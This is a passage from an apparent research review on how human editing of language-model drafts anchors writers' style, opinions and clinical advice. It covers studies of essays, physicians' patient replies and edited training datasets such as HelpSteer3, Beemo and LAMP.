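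The edits were personal. One participant replaced "cozy" with "comfortable", others switched to British spelling or added religious language to a eulogy, and one removed flowery phrases while another added clichés. A participant who never put a space after a comma when writing alone added two lines to a draft, also without those spaces and with a typo. The lines raised the text's similarity to the participant's own writing from 0.57 to 0.80. Correcting the typo and the spacing lowered the score to 0.70.

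Editors are more likely to agree on well-known features of model writing, but they did not remove even these consistently. Participants deleted 23% of the 254 em dashes in the drafts, and the edited texts had five times as many contractions as the drafts. Participants left lesser-known features almost unchanged. Words such as "exploring", "guiding" and "understanding" each appeared 20 to 50 times in the model's texts and at most once in the unaided texts, which contained about a third as many words in total. Participants had 15 to 30 opportunities to remove each of these words and did so about twice.

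People may have failed to notice these words, or noticed them and had no objection. Either way, a trace that nobody removes will be in nearly every edited response, and repeated training could reinforce it. Editing reduced similarity to the model about twice as much on the tasks where participants gave personal style the highest importance as on the rest. Someone paid to edit answers to strangers' questions has less at stake than these participants did, and will probably leave more of the model's style.

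### Objections to the style study

No participant wrote the same kind of text both with and without a model draft, so some of the distance between an edited eulogy and its writer's own style may come from comparing a eulogy with a birthday message. Baumler and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing the edited texts with model texts for the same tasks as the writer's unaided ones, so both comparisons were between different kinds of text. But a model's style may well vary less from task to task than a person's does, which would make the edited texts look closer to the model's style. The writer's style also had to be inferred from only two short texts, which LUAR often could not match to each other. The effect of −1.43 may therefore exaggerate how far participants fell short of their own style.

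The finding that edited texts were more alike is more reliable, because it compares texts by different people and doesn't depend on knowing anyone's personal style. A smaller problem is that the drafts were nearly 50% longer than the average unaided text. Embeddings of short texts are probably noisier, which could make the unaided texts look more varied than they are.

Participants also knew that nobody would receive their apologies or hear their vows, and they might have edited more carefully for a real friend or a real wedding. This seriously limits conclusions about personal writing, but it matters less for revision-based training data, whose editors are also paid to work on texts for people they will never meet.

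LUAR may count features that writers don't care about, such as the spacing after commas. If so, participants could be right that the edited texts represent them, and the score would be measuring something else. This matters for judging whether someone has been misrepresented, but less for training, since a model learns from the whole text, including features the writer doesn't care about. The choice of embedding can also change the result. When Baumler and colleagues tested whether the drafts began closer to the style of white participants than of others, LUAR and CISR gave opposite results, though with only 10 people in one group and 23 in the other. The two agreed on the main comparisons.

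### Suggestions that take sides

A draft also contains a choice of points and often an opinion. Most experiments on how these affect writers have used autocomplete suggestions instead of full drafts. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest saw suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue to some participants that social media is good for society and to others that it is bad. The suggestions appeared when participants paused, and pressing tab accepted them word by word.

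People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. A later survey question showed smaller shifts in opinion, with 45% of those with the favourable assistant saying social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. Only 10% of people who agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed with it, noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced.

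Comparing the two assistants gives an estimate of the anchoring index, with their suggestions standing in for drafts. Jakesch and colleagues scored each sentence as 1 if it argued that social media is good, −1 if it argued that it is bad, and 0 otherwise. Each assistant moved the average post about 0.29 toward its side, compared with the unaided group, so the two assisted groups differed by about 0.58. Raters judged that 86% of the full sentences the assistants suggested took the intended side, so the two sets of suggestions differed by at most about 1.7 on average. Dividing 0.58 by 1.7 gives an index of about a third. Including suggestions that completed a sentence the participant had begun would raise the index, because only 62% of these took the intended side.

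Convenience explains some of the effect but not all of it. People's opinions shifted more when they finished in under 160 seconds (0.38) than when they took four to six minutes (0.20). But participants took only 11.5% of their sentences whole from the assistant and wrote 63% without any help. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) looked for the assistants' influence in those unassisted parts. They analysed 1,291 sessions from the same experiment, so their figures aren't an independent replication, but they also interviewed 19 new participants.

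A person who saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as addiction or loneliness, had about four times the odds of covering it in the post. When only the words people typed themselves were counted, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. Some of this association probably arose because the assistant continued whatever the participant had just written, so someone already writing about loneliness would get suggestions about loneliness. The interviews support at least some real influence, though. One participant said that "misinformation" and "hate speech" would not have come to mind without the suggestions. Others wrote about a suggested topic to argue against it.

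The interviewees also edited the suggestions they accepted, mostly without changing the framing. One was given the sentence "overall, social media is good for society" and deleted "overall", doubting that the benefits outweighed the harms. This made the sentence less of an overall judgment but kept the assistant's framing. Another interviewee described the edited result as "the same ideas, but just written differently". Rewording like this would produce a large edit distance.

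### Why the model matters for diversity

Jakesch and colleagues built their assistants to be biased, but Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, used assistants with no assigned opinion. Their 38 hired writers produced 300 short essays on ten topics, such as what students should learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further on people's preferences. When writing with a model, they could press a key to see five possible continuations.

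The writers used GPT-3 and InstructGPT about equally, accepting a suggestion for around 70% of their requests and taking about a third of each essay's characters from the model. But only InstructGPT made the essays more alike. A program summarised each essay as a list of key points, and the average overlap between essays on the same topic was 0.154 for unaided essays, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. The increase with InstructGPT is small but statistically significant. Writers apparently relied on both models to the same degree, but InstructGPT's five suggestions were more similar to each other than GPT-3's (0.20 against 0.11). The diversity lost therefore depends on how similar the drafts are to one another as well as on the anchoring weight.

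Padmakumar and He found that the writers' own sentences were no more repetitive when they had a model's help. This seems to conflict with Bhat and colleagues, but the two teams measured different things. A person can take up a suggested topic in their own words, which would change what they write about without making their phrases more like anyone else's. An assistant that keeps suggesting text that favors one side is also likely to affect a person's own sentences more than one that offers five continuations on request.

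### From a suggestion to a full draft

A suggestion stays out of the text if the writer ignores it, while a sentence in a draft stays in. In the social media experiment, about a quarter of participants accepted no suggestions. Suggestions also arrive after the writer has started and adapt to what is already on the page, whereas a draft arrives with its order of points and its conclusion settled. An editor who disagrees with that structure has to take it apart, so one would expect a draft to influence the writer more. However, suggestions interrupt people as they think, which drafts don't.

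The experiment in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) falls between the two. The researchers asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them a chatbot to use however they liked. Heavy use of the chatbot was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. Heavy users also reported that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, unlike the participants who edited drafts for style. But people chose how much to use the chatbot, and those with no firm view on money may have been more willing to let it write the essay.

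*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which 1,501 British adults each gave their opinions on three political proposals. Participants rated their agreement, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the bullet points or the participant's own paragraph, and the participant edited it until it reflected their opinion. The study therefore has a text that the same person wrote on the same question without a draft, which most studies of editing lack.

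Participants edited only 23% of the paragraphs, and most of those edits were minor. Readers who did not know that AI was involved rated the AI-assisted paragraphs as 4.5 points more extreme than the writers' own on a 100-point scale, 7.8 points more confident and 23.4 points more informative. The writers also seemed more alike, because ratings varied less for the assisted paragraphs on 22 of the 29 qualities that readers judged. Even so, participants preferred the assisted paragraph to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better.

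Such light editing may overstate how strongly the draft anchored participants. They had already written their opinion once, and may have seen little point in correcting a second version for an experiment. Some must also have found the assisted paragraph clearer. But clarity doesn't explain why participants accepted paragraphs that made them seem more extreme, when most said they would not want this.

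The political opinions became more extreme while the essays on money became more neutral, probably because the models in the political experiment started from a stated opinion and argued for it, while heavy chatbot users writing about money could also let the model choose the position. The models changed how participants came across less when participants supplied more of their own writing. Averaged over 20 qualities, the shift was 10.5 points when the model had only the rating, 10.2 with bullet points, and 4.8 when it was asked to rewrite the participant's full paragraph. Abdulhai and colleagues found a similar problem in edits to student essays. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, dropped "perhaps" and added that the country would be ready once it could introduce the cars efficiently.

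Röttger and colleagues also tested whether warning people would help. They recruited 669 new participants and showed a random subset warnings that they had to acknowledge before editing, for example that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited or which paragraph they preferred.

Changing the drafts was more effective. In a further experiment with 769 people, telling the model to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce the added extremity, but having it write several paragraphs and using programs trained on readers' ratings to pick the one closest to the writer's apparent position cut it from 7.4 points to 3.4. However, participants preferred the selected paragraphs to their own only 49% of the time, compared with 59% for the ordinary drafts. The selected paragraphs also made writers seem less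 confident and less clear than the ordinary drafts did, and participants had welcomed gains in both.

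## Physicians editing replies drafted by a model

Since 2023, hospitals have been connecting models such as GPT-4 to their patient portals, so that physicians see a draft reply beside a patient's message. The physician has to judge whether a symptom can wait, and the patient may act on the answer the same evening. Physicians are trained to make these decisions and are legally responsible for them, which should make them less likely to be swayed by a draft than people writing essays for a study.

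### Six oncologists in Boston

Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, tested this with six radiation oncologists at Brigham and Women's Hospital. GPT-4 generated 100 fictional cancer patients, each with a short medical record and a message, and an oncologist on the team corrected them. Each physician first answered 26 messages from scratch, then edited GPT-4's drafts for 26 messages until the replies were clinically acceptable to send. The physicians did not know where the drafts came from, and thought a human had written 31% of them.

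One invented patient, two weeks into radiotherapy and chemotherapy for lung cancer, wrote that he was unusually tired and wondered whether to worry. In a sample reply from the study materials, the writer asked about other symptoms and which daily tasks were difficult, then explained that this kind of fatigue usually peaks a week or two after treatment ends. GPT-4's draft contained no questions, but had five numbered tips on naps, light exercise and small meals, and advice to tell the care team if things got worse.

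Replies averaged 34 words when physicians wrote from scratch, 169 in the model's drafts and 160 after physicians edited the drafts. With the from-scratch replies as the unanchored group, the one-draft anchoring index is (160 − 34) / (169 − 34), or 0.93. The index is almost the same for readability, where the from-scratch replies scored 67, the drafts 45 and the edited replies 46 (higher scores mean easier text). Effort must explain part of this, since a busy oncologist will not type out five tips on fatigue but may be happy to leave them in a draft.

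Chen and colleagues also sorted the replies by ten kinds of content, such as education about the illness, advice on self-care, and instructions to come in. Physicians writing from scratch more often told patients to come in or said they would do something themselves, such as order a test. The drafts more often had long explanations, self-care advice and plans for what to do if symptoms got worse. The mix of content in the edited replies was similar to that of the drafts (p = 0.81) but differed from that of the from-scratch replies (p < 0.0001). The comparison covers only totals, so cutting advice from one reply and adding it to another would leave the mix unchanged.

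In 11 of 156 reviews, the physicians judged that the draft would risk severe harm if sent unedited, and in one that it could cause death, mostly because GPT-4 had misjudged how urgent the case was. *The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance* (2023), a fuller account of the experiment by the same team, reports that physicians made larger changes to drafts they considered harmful or unacceptable. They often added the words "to come in". The edited replies still recommended direct action less often than replies physicians wrote from scratch. The evidence is weaker for urgent visits specifically. Two physicians had answered 56 of the messages, and the difference was significant with only one of the two sets of answers.

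### How far two physicians agree

Those 56 messages also show how much physicians agreed with each other. Chen and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two physicians each answer 100 messages and each tell 30 of the patients to come in. If both picked their 30 at random, they would agree on about 58 messages: 9 where both wanted a visit (0.3 × 0.3) and 49 where neither did (0.7 × 0.7). If they actually agree on 62, they both tell the same 11 patients to come in, and kappa is (0.62 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.10. If they agree on 80, they both tell the same 20 patients to come in, and kappa is about 0.52.

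In the experiment, average kappa across the kinds of content was 0.10 when physicians wrote from scratch and 0.52 when they edited. The low agreement between replies written from scratch is probably not specific to these six physicians. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, had three clinicians answer the same 40 primary care messages from scratch. They estimated that using one clinician's reply as the draft for another would save only 24% of the editing. The best model they tried would save 26%, so its drafts were about as close to a clinician's reply as a colleague's reply would be. But these estimates assume that the editor revises until the text matches what she would have written alone, which means an anchoring weight of zero.

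The rise in kappa has a mechanical side. Both physicians received the same draft, and if both had returned it untouched they would have agreed perfectly. A kappa of 0.52 therefore means that their edits brought back a good deal of disagreement. (Kappa can also be low when nearly all replies contain the same thing, because chance agreement is then very high.)

Chen and colleagues suggest that drafts may make care more consistent, since patients with the same problem get similar advice whoever answers, and may give patients explanations that physicians have no time to write. They also raise the concern that physicians may have adopted GPT-4's assessment instead of using it to phrase their own, in which case two approvals of one draft are worth less than two separate opinions.

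Because each message had only one draft, the study can't show whether physicians adopted the draft's advice or recognised it as good. With two drafts per message, one recommending a visit and the other recommending waiting, physicians' answers should differ depending on which draft they receive if they adopt its advice, and be much the same if they recognise good advice. The content results suggest that adoption is more likely, because the edited replies took on the drafts' reluctance to recommend action, and the drafts' main fault was misjudging urgency.

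Another weakness is that every physician wrote replies from scratch first and edited drafts second, so practice or boredom could have contributed to the difference. Practice is unlikely to make replies nearly five times longer, but a bored physician might edit less, which would raise both the anchoring index and kappa. However, the messages in the second stage were new to each physician, so nobody was editing towards an answer they had already written.

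### Eye surgeons and advice that was "not completely wrong"

In a later experiment that randomised the order, nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025, *Editing with AI*). For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft from GPT-4o, and a third could change the draft only by giving the model instructions.

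Answers written from scratch averaged 90 characters, and those that started from a model draft averaged 335. Sharma and colleagues don't give the average length of all the drafts, but it works out at about 357, so the anchoring index is 0.92, almost the same as in Boston. But the doctors left 110 of the 144 drafts unchanged, which is an anchoring weight of 1, and cut the other 34 from 356 characters to 264 on average, for an index of about 0.66.

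The doctors probably left drafts unchanged largely to save time. Writing an answer from scratch took 52 seconds on average. Editing took 28, but only because most drafts needed no typing. When the doctors did change a draft, they took 50 seconds, about as long as writing their own answer. One doctor would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he left the draft's advice of one week because it was "not completely wrong". He knew what he would have preferred, so this looks more like saved effort than a changed opinion, though a colleague thought that over time the drafts "can manipulate our thinking". Either way, a patient would receive advice that the doctor who approved it does not normally give.

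Whether that is bad depends on the advice. Another doctor observed that some surgeons tell patients to return the next day and others the next week, and that a hospital would want everyone to give the same answer. A third pointed out that rural patients swim in borewells and city patients in pools, so a good answer about swimming depends on where the patient lives.

Other doctors in the study rated the edited answers as more accurate, more complete and less harmful than those written from scratch. They rated 14 of the from-scratch answers and 7 of the edited ones as harmful. The raters did not know how each answer was written, but a one-line answer is easy to tell from a paragraph, and longer answers look more complete. Still, it seems likely that these drafts improved the answers on average. The doctors who edited the drafts also caught some outright mistakes. GPT-4o had denied that surgeons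 put a needle in the eye during the operation, and both doctors who received that draft corrected it.

### Faulty drafts

It is hard to tell from mostly good drafts how often physicians let a serious error through. Joshua Biro and colleagues therefore included drafts with known errors in a 2025 experiment in *npj Digital Medicine*. According to the PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed 18 drafted replies, four of which contained errors. Each error got past at least 13 of the 20. The average physician missed two thirds of the errors, and only one dealt with all four.

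The errors were a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes) mistaken for a stomach bug. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth of the physicians must have edited each draft but left its error in. A developer who takes any edit as proof that someone checked the answer would be wrong about these edited replies.

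The miss rate is similar to that of the translation students, who left about half to 70% of their drafts' errors uncorrected. But translators can find the right answer in the source text, whereas physicians have to supply it themselves. None of Biro's physicians answered the same messages without a draft, so some might have missed the blood clot anyway, or given outdated vaccine advice from memory. Most physicians also left in the draft's misspelling of a drug name, though, and hardly any of them would have made that same error on their own.

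A better comparison is a mammogram experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly, respectively. These radiologists were choosing a category, not editing text, but the suggestions had a large effect on their judgement. The effect was smaller among the most experienced.

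Biro and colleagues suspect that the good drafts made the bad ones harder to catch. Most of the 18 drafts were fine, and people pay less attention to a tool that is usually right. In their survey, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts.

### What physicians do with drafts at work

In all of these experiments, the researchers decided who got a draft, but physicians in a hospital can usually click one button to edit the draft or another to start a blank reply. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, analysed 919 replies by 100 clinicians at the university hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands. The drafts came from GPT-4 through Epic, a widely used medical records system. The clinicians started from the draft in 58% of cases.

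| How the reply began | Replies | Overlap with the draft | Words in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 390 | 16% | 34 |
| From the draft, under a tenth kept | 302 | 58% | 37 |
| From the draft, a tenth or more kept | 227 | 86% | 54 |

The last two columns are medians. The overlap column uses ROUGE-1, described in the article as the share of the draft's words that the clinician used in the final message. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues used a different score, BLEU-1, to separate the second row from the third. The second row is hard to interpret because clinicians kept under a tenth of the draft by one score and more than half of it by the other.

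The 86% in the bottom row isn't good evidence of strong anchoring, because the replies behind it were selected twice. First, the clinicians chose which drafts to use. Suppose that a physician writing from scratch would share 85% of the draft's words in her replies to three messages in ten, and 15% in the other seven. She uses the draft for those three, because it matches what she had in mind, and writes the rest herself. The overlap among the drafts she used is 85%, even though they didn't influence what she wrote. Second, the researchers calculated the 86% after excluding replies that kept little of the draft. The bottom row includes only a quarter of all 919 replies. The blank replies can't serve as the from-scratch baseline for λ, because they went to different patients.

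A physician who clicks on the blank reply instead of the model's draft probably found the draft unhelpful or did not think it worth reading. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that clinicians in a New York health system started from the draft in 19.4% of the cases where they saw one, in a study of more than 55,000 messages. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists rates of 12%, 17.5% and 20% in other studies of live use, and in one of those, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. The Boston oncologists in Chen's study had no button for a blank reply. People whose job is to edit a model's answers for training data have, in effect, no such button either, so Chen's results are probably a better guide to their work than hospital records are.

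Low use doesn't always mean that physicians rejected the drafts. In the New York system, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), the software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response. Use rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital refined its prompts, so the quality of the drafts did matter. A physician may also read a draft, choose the blank reply, and write something the draft suggested. In Groningen, clinicians who chose the blank reply took a median of 34 seconds to do so, compared with 53 for those who kept at least a tenth of the draft, so many who started from a blank reply may not have read the draft closely.

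*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) measured all of a physician's replies once drafts were available, which avoided the bias from physicians choosing which drafts to use. At UC San Diego Health, 52 volunteers got access at one of two randomly assigned dates, and 70 colleagues without access were a further comparison group. Across 10,679 replies, access was associated with 17.9% longer replies and 21.8% more reading time, but no significant change in writing time. This average includes replies for which the physician did not use the draft, so the effect on the others must have been larger. If physicians there used about a fifth of the drafts, as in New York, the replies that used them would have been roughly twice as long as otherwise.

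The San Diego article also prints some drafts next to the replies that physicians sent. For one patient, the draft began by expressing pleasure that a painful knee had improved, then suggested an X-ray or physical therapy for the elbow. The physician kept the first sentence and replaced the rest, explaining that an X-ray was unlikely to show much and that an examination should come first. Another physician kept the remarks about the Fourth of July and a trip to Thailand but added a concern about a drug's dose. These examples may not be typical, since Tai-Seale and colleagues chose them. They show the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found, perhaps because these physicians knew their patients and would have to deal with the consequences.

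Clinicians seem to treat another kind of draft similarly. Some hospitals use software that listens to a visit and writes the clinical note. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, eight coders reviewed 200 such visits and found edits to orders, such as lab tests, in 40.0% and to symptoms in 30.3%, but edits to language style in only 7.2%. The clinician remembers the visit, which makes a wrong fact easier to spot than wrong advice. Physicians also vary widely in how much they edit. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, the average share of words that a physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

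Most of the records from live use date from 2023 and 2024, and the drafts have improved since. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) asked six clinicians to rate replies to 51 messages without knowing their source. On a scale from 1 to 4, the clinicians rated the editing effort at 2.38 for Epic's drafts, 1.46 for those from a system built on GPT-4.1 and 1.41 for those from one built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Physicians will presumably reject fewer of these better drafts, but they may not save much time unless they check less. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), a study of 24 cases, three physicians changed only an estimated 8.3% of the reports a model had drafted, but they still had to check every statement.

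## What published datasets of edited responses contain

The experiments above were designed to study editing. Developers pay for edited responses to use as training data, and they set rules for which drafts editors receive, what editors may change and which edits count as good. NVIDIA has published its edited responses in HelpSteer3. Meta and the Chinese company Baichuan have described how they collected theirs but have not released the texts. Researchers have also published two datasets for other purposes, Beemo and LAMP. Unlike the developers' data, these include texts on the same tasks by people who never saw the drafts.

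### Which drafts reach an editor

For Llama 3 (2024), Meta had annotators converse with its models and showed them answers from two different models to each message. The annotator chose one and rated how much better it was, from "marginally" to "significantly". Meta then encouraged the annotator to improve the chosen answer, either by editing it or by telling the model what to change. If the annotator only gave the model feedback, the "edited" response may contain no text written by a person. Some prompts ended up with three answers, with the edited one ranked first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. Annotators rarely edited an answer they had found worse.

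*Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a process that gave editors weaker drafts. Baichuan's three best models produced five responses to each prompt, and a model acting as judge scored them. Baichuan dropped the prompt if all five scores were high or nearly the same. Annotators ranked the remaining responses and scored them for helpfulness, fluency and safety. Baichuan sent a prompt to be modified only when every response to it scored low. The editors sometimes also received a language model's critique of the draft, so a model could supply both the answer and a list of its faults.

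HelpSteer3's editors worked on drafts of middling quality, because Wang and colleagues had removed the best and the worst. Three to five people each wrote a comment of 50 to 250 words on every draft, starting with a rating from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". The editors, who were a separate group, then received the three comments that agreed most.

Llama 3 editors worked on an answer they had just rated the better of two, while Baichuan editors worked on answers that were all unsatisfactory. We should expect the Llama 3 editors to keep more of the draft even if both groups were equally anchored, because someone who has just marked an answer as significantly better has little reason to rewrite it.

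### Rules that keep a text close to its draft

HelpSteer3's rule against unrequested changes has the strongest effect. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the prompt was only "Tourism marriage". The draft was about weddings abroad, and listed eight aspects and ten popular destinations. One commentator thought some points were too generic, such as the one about "unique experiences". The edit labelled as good deletes that point and leaves the rest unchanged.

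The edit labelled as bad also deletes that point, along with one about the local economy. It adds a warning that vendors may charge more in popular places, and says that many couples marry legally at home and hold a symbolic ceremony abroad to avoid paperwork. Nearly everything an editor added from their own knowledge in this example is in the bad edit.

The label makes sense for training a model to edit according to comments. Wang and colleagues also had reason to distrust editors who disagreed with the comments, since the commentators were right much more often in samples of these disagreements. Editors have more reason to overlook a serious problem, because they have to fix it rather than just mention it. The bad edits shortened responses by 122 characters on average and the good ones lengthened them by 33, probably because deleting is easier than writing. The rule therefore stops editors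 from avoiding work, but also from using their own judgement.

A rule that editors change only what the comments mention produces a high measured anchoring weight even in editors who are not anchored. Suppose a draft differs in ten ways from what an editor would have written, and the comments mention three of them. If she follows the rule, she changes those three and leaves the other seven, so her measured weight is 0.7, although she might have changed all ten without the rule. In general, the measured weight is 1 − c, where c is the share of the differences that the comments mention.

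The comments may also be anchored, because their writers had read the draft. Nobody in the example questioned whether a two-word prompt needed a list of eight aspects. Someone writing without a draft might have written one paragraph or asked what the user meant.

The average lengths are consistent with anchoring. Edited responses to general prompts averaged 1,749 characters, compared with 1,715 for the drafts. For science and mathematics, the averages were 1,582 and 1,609. Only code changed much, from 2,244 to 3,026, probably because editors added explanations and handled special cases. But individual responses often became much longer or shorter. The change in length for general prompts had a standard deviation of 758 characters, so many editors must have added or removed whole paragraphs. The stable average could also mean that the drafts were already about the right length, and we can't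 tell without answers written from scratch for comparison. Wang and colleagues note that human edits keep most of a draft's tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes.

### Three answers to the same prompt

*Beemo* comes closest to a controlled comparison, because each of its 2,187 prompts has an answer by a person, a model's draft and an edited version of that draft. Artemova, Lucas and colleagues (2024) built it to test programs that detect machine-written text. The prompts and the human answers come from an existing dataset, No Robots. One of ten open models answered each prompt again, and a team of 25 experienced editors revised the models' answers.

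The table gives their average lengths in tokens. The last column is the one-draft anchoring index, which Artemova and colleagues don't calculate. It uses averages instead of medians.

| Type of prompt | Person's answer | Model's draft | Edited draft | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied text | 27 | 83 | 61 | 0.60 |
| Other questions | 89 | 186 | 128 | 0.40 |
| Open-ended writing | 226 | 306 | 278 | 0.66 |
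| Rewriting a text | 241 | 250 | 243 | 0.22 |
| Summaries | 74 | 143 | 98 | 0.35 |
| All | 153 | 216 | 184 | 0.49 |

On average, the editors brought the length of the drafts about halfway to that of the human answers. The index for the oncologists in Boston was 0.93, but they were answering patients' messages and had no instructions to shorten the drafts, whereas Beemo's guidelines told editors to remove repetition and the introductory sentences that AI assistants tend to add. The value for rewriting means little because those drafts were only ten tokens longer than the human answers.

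The index also assumes that, without a draft, Beemo's editors would have written answers as long as those in No Robots, which different people wrote for a different project. If the editors tend to write longer answers, some of the draft's apparent influence comes from their own habit.

Beemo's rules, like HelpSteer3's, excluded some drafts from editing. Editors could mark a draft "Too bad" or "Already perfect" instead of revising it, and Artemova and colleagues discarded both kinds. They reasoned that a user who gets a hopeless answer will ask for another one instead of repairing it. The guidelines recommended changing 20% to 40% of the text but let editors use their own judgement.

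The editors changed about 70% on average. Some reported that the range was hard to keep to, and that rewriting a whole section could work better than fixing its parts, especially in summaries and open-ended writing. Artemova and colleagues report that the core content of the drafts stayed the same even when the editors changed a lot. They give no measurement of this, but some of their examples show how it can be true. A model's shopping list for burritos had tortillas, meat, vegetables, cheese and sauce. The editor's list had eight items, such as "chopped lettuce, tomatoes, and onions". Almost every line is different, but the editor's list includes all five of the model's items in the same order.

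Most people would put tortillas on the list anyway, so the example doesn't prove anchoring. It does show that an editor can change a high percentage of a draft and still keep its plan. In other examples, editors kept little of the draft. When asked to turn a text into a love note for a sticky note, a model wrote a paragraph about sunshine and melodies, and the editor replaced it with three short sentences built on a pun.

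### What professional writers remove

Beemo's editors aimed to make text sound human, while Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, asked professional writers to make model-written prose good. The researchers started with published paragraphs, mostly fiction from the *New Yorker* and travel and food writing from the *New York Times*. GPT-4o turned each paragraph into a writing instruction, and then GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.1 wrote a new paragraph from it. The researchers prompted the models to avoid clichés and ornamental language.

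The LAMP corpus contains 8,035 edits to 1,057 model-written paragraphs of roughly 200 words each, or about eight edits per paragraph. Eighteen writers, all graduates or students of master's programmes in creative writing, edited the paragraphs with no limit on what they could change. They usually took about three hours for a batch of 25, or seven minutes per paragraph.

The writers labelled every edit with one of seven categories, which Chakrabarty and colleagues had developed from an earlier round of editing by eight writers. Awkward wording accounted for 28% of the edits, poor sentence structure for 20%, unnecessary explanation for 18% and clichés for 17%. The rest dealt with overwrought prose, missing detail and inconsistent tenses. The writers made much the same kinds of edits to paragraphs from all three models, and rated the paragraphs about equally good.

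Most of these edits changed the draft's wording but kept its meaning. Replacements made up 74% of them, deletions 18% and insertions 8%. A program that scores how close two passages are in meaning classified 70% of the edits other than deletions as keeping the meaning. That leaves about two changes of meaning per paragraph, plus one or two deletions. Some of these changes were large. One draft mentioned a brief reprieve from the unsaid words floating between the characters. The writer changed this to give a woman time to think of what to say, because she had not told the others that her boyfriend was black.

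Even these editors left much of the models' phrasing in place. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for grammatical patterns that are common in the models' paragraphs and rare or absent in the published ones, such as those that produce "a mix of pride and" or "the weight of past grievances". For the five patterns they list, the writers edited between 27% and 54% of the cases and missed or accepted the rest. These professional writers, who were paid to improve the prose, still did better than the people editing vows and condolence letters, who deleted 23% of the em dashes.

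Three writers edited the same 50 paragraphs differently. One made 9.4 edits per paragraph, and the other two made 6.0 and 6.3. On average, a little over half of each passage that one writer marked overlapped with passages that another had marked. All three objected to a phrase about numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". One shortened it so that the numbers stared back, another wrote a new image of numbers barrelling over one another, and the third deleted it. If this is typical, editing removes some of the models' shared phrases and replaces them with different ones, which makes the data more varied. The phrases that nobody marks remain in every version.

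Chakrabarty and colleagues tested whether the edits helped by having 12 of the writers rank three versions of each of 200 paragraphs: the model's original, a writer's edit and an automatic edit by the same model. For the automatic edits, the model was given examples of the writers' changes and, for half of the paragraphs, the passages a writer had marked. Three writers ranked each set, and none judged a paragraph they had worked on. The writer's edit came first 65% of the time and had an average rank of 1.5, compared with 2.0 for the automatic edit and 2.5 for the original.

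The ranking is good evidence that professional editing improved the drafts. It doesn't show that an edited paragraph is as good as one written from scratch, because the published paragraphs were not among the choices. The judges had also spent hours looking for the seven kinds of fault, and may have preferred versions without them more strongly than ordinary readers would.

### Edited text that evades detectors

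Artemova and colleagues conclude from their Beemo dataset that expert editing evades detection, although several detectors still recognise many of the edited texts. Partly for this reason, their conclusion conflicts less than it seems to with the style study by Baumler and colleagues, in which edited texts stayed closer to the model's style than to the writer's.

Artemova and colleagues evaluate detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect detection 100%. The table shows five of their 33 detector configurations. The "log probability" detector measures how predictable the text is to the language model Qwen2-7B, and the "entropy" detector measures the uncertainty in that model's prediction of each next word.

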